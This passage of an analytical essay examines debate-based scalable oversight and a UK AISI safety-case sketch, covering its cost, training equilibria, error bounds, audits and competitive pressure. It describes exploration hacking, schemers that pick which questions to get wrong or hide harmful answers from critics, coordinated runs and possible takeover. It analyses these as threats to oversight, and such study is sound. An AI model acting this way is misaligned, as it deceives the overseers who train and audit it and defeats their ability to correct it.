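4. The remaining errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

All four have to hold. If a developer were 90% sure of each, and the doubts were independent, they could be only about 66% sure of the conclusion.

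### Reaching the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, neither debater can gain by changing its strategy. The sketch first requires a proof that a suitable pair of debaters exists, in which Bob, the estimator, needs only a polynomial factor more computation than Alice, the prover. A protocol can meet this requirement and still be impractical. In prover-estimator debate, the bound on Bob's computation grows only in proportion to the length of the question, yet in the earlier ten-level example it came to 91,000 years per question.

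Training also has to find these debaters. As weak evidence that it can, UK AISI notes in its summary of the sketch that an algorithm can solve similar games in linear time if a table lists every option. Debate has no such table, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{400}$ possible 100-word statements, so even a linear-time algorithm would take far too long. UK AISI concedes that there may be "bad constants or exponents" here, partly because a model may use heuristics to reach conclusions that it can't easily support with a deductive argument. When Guan and Hou tried to train the protocol, neither debater learned its role.

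Training may settle somewhere other than the equilibrium. A model could avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a certain type of counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Its reward would level off just as it would at the equilibrium, and longer training wouldn't necessarily help.

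UK AISI suggests several tests. One is to keep training Bob against a frozen copy of Alice and see whether her reward falls. Another is to sample many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward further exploration could bring. Both need computation that the theorem doesn't count, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how to make such tests reliable.

### What the proof covers

The theorem contributes most to the second claim. Nobody can compare the agent's answers with the truth, so the sketch compares them with those of a hypothetical process, *M*. This process writes out every argument and counterargument, then has a simulated human judge consider every path. Running it would take far too much computation. The proof is supposed to show that debate gives the same answers as *M* would if its inputs were slightly wrong.

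Whether *M* would give true answers is a separate question. A debater might use "safe" to mean "passed every test" in one sub-claim and "will do no harm" in another. A judge who sees each sub-claim separately may accept both, although the conclusion doesn't follow. Cross-examination penalises this inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. For *M*'s answers to be true, the simulated judge must also predict people accurately, and people must be right often enough on the questions they are asked.

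The sketch also requires *M* to be stable, meaning that small errors in its inputs don't change its answers. UK AISI left a blank space for the evidence of this. The July 2026 correction to the definition of stability has since made the claim harder to defend, because many arguments no longer achieve the saving stated in the 2025 theorem. A developer who had used that theorem as evidence would have had to revise the safety case.

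UK AISI points out that instability might make a system less useful without making it dangerous, if the protocol returns no answer to unstable questions. The developer would still have to run the protocol on those questions. If 40% of questions go unanswered and each attempt takes the same computation, each useful answer takes two thirds more computation on average than if every question were answered.

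### Debating every answer

To support the third claim, the developer keeps training the agent during deployment. The developer updates the model's weights only at intervals but uses debate to evaluate every answer and action, so the overhead continues for as long as the system runs.

Running one debate on each of a million answers would cost $5,000 at half a cent per debate, the price in an early training experiment with small models. But one debate may catch very little. In a sampling debate with ρ = 4 and five levels, catching any given lie with 99% probability takes 4,714 debates per answer. That would cost about $24 million for all the answers at the same price, and probably more because these debates are longer. Human judges would need about 79,000 working years to decide them all, so the developer would have to rely on a simulated judge.

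As a further check on research papers, a separately trained version of the model debates each paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate has an independent 50% chance of exposing a false paper, about one in a million false papers will pass 20 debates. If each debate also has a 1% chance of rejecting a true paper, 20 debates will reject 18% of true papers. A false paper could still pass all 20 debates if the judge can't recognize its flaw.

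### A million answers

The theorem for prover-estimator debate limits Alice's wrong answers to a fraction 5ε, and reducing that limit tenfold raises the bound on Bob's computation a hundredfold.

| ε | Limit on wrong answers per million | Bound on Bob, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.0002 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.0000002 | 1 | $10^{10}$ |

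Reaching the last row requires more computation for Bob, and the theorem's assumptions about Alice must also hold on all but a fraction ε of questions. In that row, ε is one in five million.

The consequences of the remaining errors depend on which questions they affect. Suppose the system gives 1,000 wrong answers in a million, and 100 of the million questions determine whether the company releases a dangerous new model. If the errors are random, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of those 100 answers is wrong. A system that chose which questions to get wrong could miss all 100 without making more errors in total. The guarantee allows both patterns because it limits only the average error rate over all questions.

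UK AISI assumes the worst case, in which a maximally competent schemer chooses every error. The sketch therefore has to show that the deployment is low-stakes, meaning that a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage. It uses *Z* for the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. If a run contains *N* actions and the error rate is *e*, the argument requires

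$$eN<Z$$

Suppose each run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotaging a research paper takes at least 50 bad actions. The agent can then take only ten bad actions per run, which is too few.

This works only if the error rate holds in every run. If it holds only on average, 100 runs can contain 1,000 bad actions, and the agent could behave perfectly in 80 runs and take 50 bad actions in each of the other 20. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $eN/Z$ of runs can have *Z* or more bad actions, which is also 20% here. Lowering that limit to one run in 10,000 would require an error rate 2,000 times lower. In prover-estimator debate, that would multiply the bound on Bob by four million.

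The sketch relies on continued training to maintain the error rate within each run, and on resetting the datacentre to stop runs from coordinating. Continued training can correct only the errors that debate catches. UK AISI also acknowledges that separate runs might coordinate without communicating, because they use the same underlying model.

*Z* is hard to estimate and may change. A misleading sentence that isn't strictly false might not count as an error, and a more capable agent might find a way to do the same damage in fewer steps. UK AISI expects that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet the low-stakes condition. If a single action can cause a catastrophe, an average error rate of 0.1% gives no assurance about a run of 10,000 actions.

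People may make fewer mistakes when the consequences are severe, so the remaining errors would be minor. This would help with accidental errors, but a system trying to cause harm would look for exceptions. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

### Ruling out designs

UK AISI's researchers defend limit results partly because they also see weaknesses in the alternatives: tests on current models may be too weak, and fully verifying an AI system may be too hard. RESI, a research institute whose founders include cryptographers, agrees that tests can find failures but can't show that important classes of problems are absent. It plans to map what can be achieved under explicit assumptions, including results that show what is impossible.

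Limit results are most useful for rejecting designs before anyone trains a model. If a dishonest strategy still wins when both debaters play as well as they can, better training won't fix the protocol and may make the outcome worse. If honesty wins, developers at least know there is an honest strategy for training to find. A few theorists may be able to check this without a large training run.

A method that fails in the limit can still be useful before then. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice's accuracy under direct judging peaked before it fell, so a developer who knew when to stop would have benefited from the method.

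A good limit result doesn't guarantee safety in practice either. Resolution, a research organisation that Irving co-founded in 2026, writes that a method like debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria. It plans to prove asymptotic guarantees under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. Its founders expect their proofs to cover only toy models, so experiments could always add to the confidence a proof provides.

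In June 2026, Tom Reed interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours. Irving said that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work for a system with superhuman heuristics. He also said that models arguing with each other become less accurate after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours. He concludes that current experiments don't yet represent superintelligence, so theory is needed. A sceptic could instead conclude that theorems about debates with many levels describe systems that don't exist and may never exist.

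Irving replies that a method can appear to work until systems become more capable than their supervisors. He compares this with Go, where a program that trains only against a weak opponent learns to exploit it, then loses badly to a strong one. This is a good reason to distrust extrapolation from current tests, but it doesn't show that a particular idealised model predicts the failure correctly. Irving says that AI companies do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well for them, and he accepts that they may be right.

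Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimism about AI safety, said in a public debate with Irving in August 2026 that aligning superintelligence is beyond current human institutions (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, removing overhead from debate as an oversight method won't be enough to align superintelligence.

### Quality per unit of cost

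Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that oversight will mainly be used on actions that people could understand given enough time, but that are too numerous to examine that closely. The developer has a budget for each action, and a better method gives more accurate oversight for the same money. A proof that a method works with unlimited resources doesn't show whether it beats the alternatives at that budget.

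Suppose the budget is $1 million for a million answers. At $50 an hour, this could pay for 72 seconds of human attention per answer, or for two hours on each of 10,000 answers picked at random. If 100 of the million answers are deliberately harmful and two hours are enough to recognise one, the random audit has a 63% chance of finding at least one. The audit does not rely on reaching an equilibrium, and finding one harmful answer may be enough to make the developer shut the system down.

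A cheap critic could improve the audit by choosing which answers people read. If the 10,000 answers it selected included half of the harmful ones, reviewers would see 50 harmful answers, compared with an average of one under random selection. Running the critic on every answer, at half a cent each, would add only $5,000. A scheming system would try to place its harmful answers where the critic wouldn't notice them, so the developer should still pick some of the answers at random.

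Shlegeris thinks early systems powerful enough to transform society may not be much more capable than people. A company could then detect a dangerous action by spending its whole budget on it, but perhaps not by spending only what it can afford for each action. He agrees that this distinction disappears for actions too subtle to detect on any budget, and the audit fails there too. The case for debate is therefore strongest where two hours, or even two months, of expert attention aren't enough.

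Delay matters as well as expense. If an agent had to wait an hour for a verdict on each of 10,000 actions, a run that would otherwise take 12 hours would take more than a year. Developers could let the agent continue and check its work afterwards, but only if a mistake in the meantime couldn't do much damage, which is the low-stakes condition again.

### Competitive pressure

Irving says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combine character training, some form of scalable oversight, and monitoring. Character training is meant to give a model good general dispositions. For oversight, he believes, but doesn't know for certain, that companies have trained reasoning models against the models' own critiques of their work. He says companies adjust these methods by experiment rather than choosing them for a guarantee. A single critique, which adds only one model call to direct judging, would fit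 this pattern.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that methods that work for superintelligence may be slower and more expensive than methods that don't. He suggested that during a temporary pause, developers might accept an algorithm two to ten times slower, but that this would be hard in a race. If a company's effective computing power doubles every six months, a twofold overhead sets it back by six months and a tenfold overhead by about 20.

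Even a tenfold overhead is enough for only shallow versions of the newer protocols. If a debate takes about as much computation as the answer it checks, that overhead allows nine debates per answer. With ρ = 2 and three levels, nine sampling debates are guaranteed to catch a lie at least 70% of the time. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the guarantee falls to about 0.9%. The developer would have to limit the system to short, robust arguments or accept that most lies on any one question might go uncaught.

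Christiano also expects resistance to a slowdown. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says that slowing down while AI systems are improving rapidly could be "very costly and painful", partly because someone could steal the systems or the methods behind them. A company that paid for expensive oversight might then lose its lead to one that didn't. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control, which also makes it harder to justify spending heavily on any one of them.

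The opposing argument is that oversight failures have much worse consequences than capability failures. Irving imagines that each happens in 20% of model generations. A company whose capability training fails gets a weak model, notices and tries again, but if oversight fails, the model might take over, with no second attempt. At a 20% failure rate, the chance of at least one oversight failure in three generations is 49%. A company that took these odds seriously would have good reason to accept a large overhead, but competition alone gives it too little incentive to do so because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

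Limit results could reduce this pressure if they showed that every low-overhead method of a certain type must fail. Irving wants researchers to publish such obstacles because they could support a pause or lead to a better algorithm. But an impossibility result can change a competitor's behaviour only if it applies to the systems that competitor is building. For example, a company could reject the lower bound on sampling queries by arguing that human judgment has more structure than the theorem assumes.

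Resolution now has money to test whether theory can affect practice. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Under the published cross-examination protocol for a varying judge, each challenge would cost $33 million, so the whole grant would pay for fewer than five. Resolution plans to spend much of its money on automated research, which could find tighter proofs and cheaper protocols.
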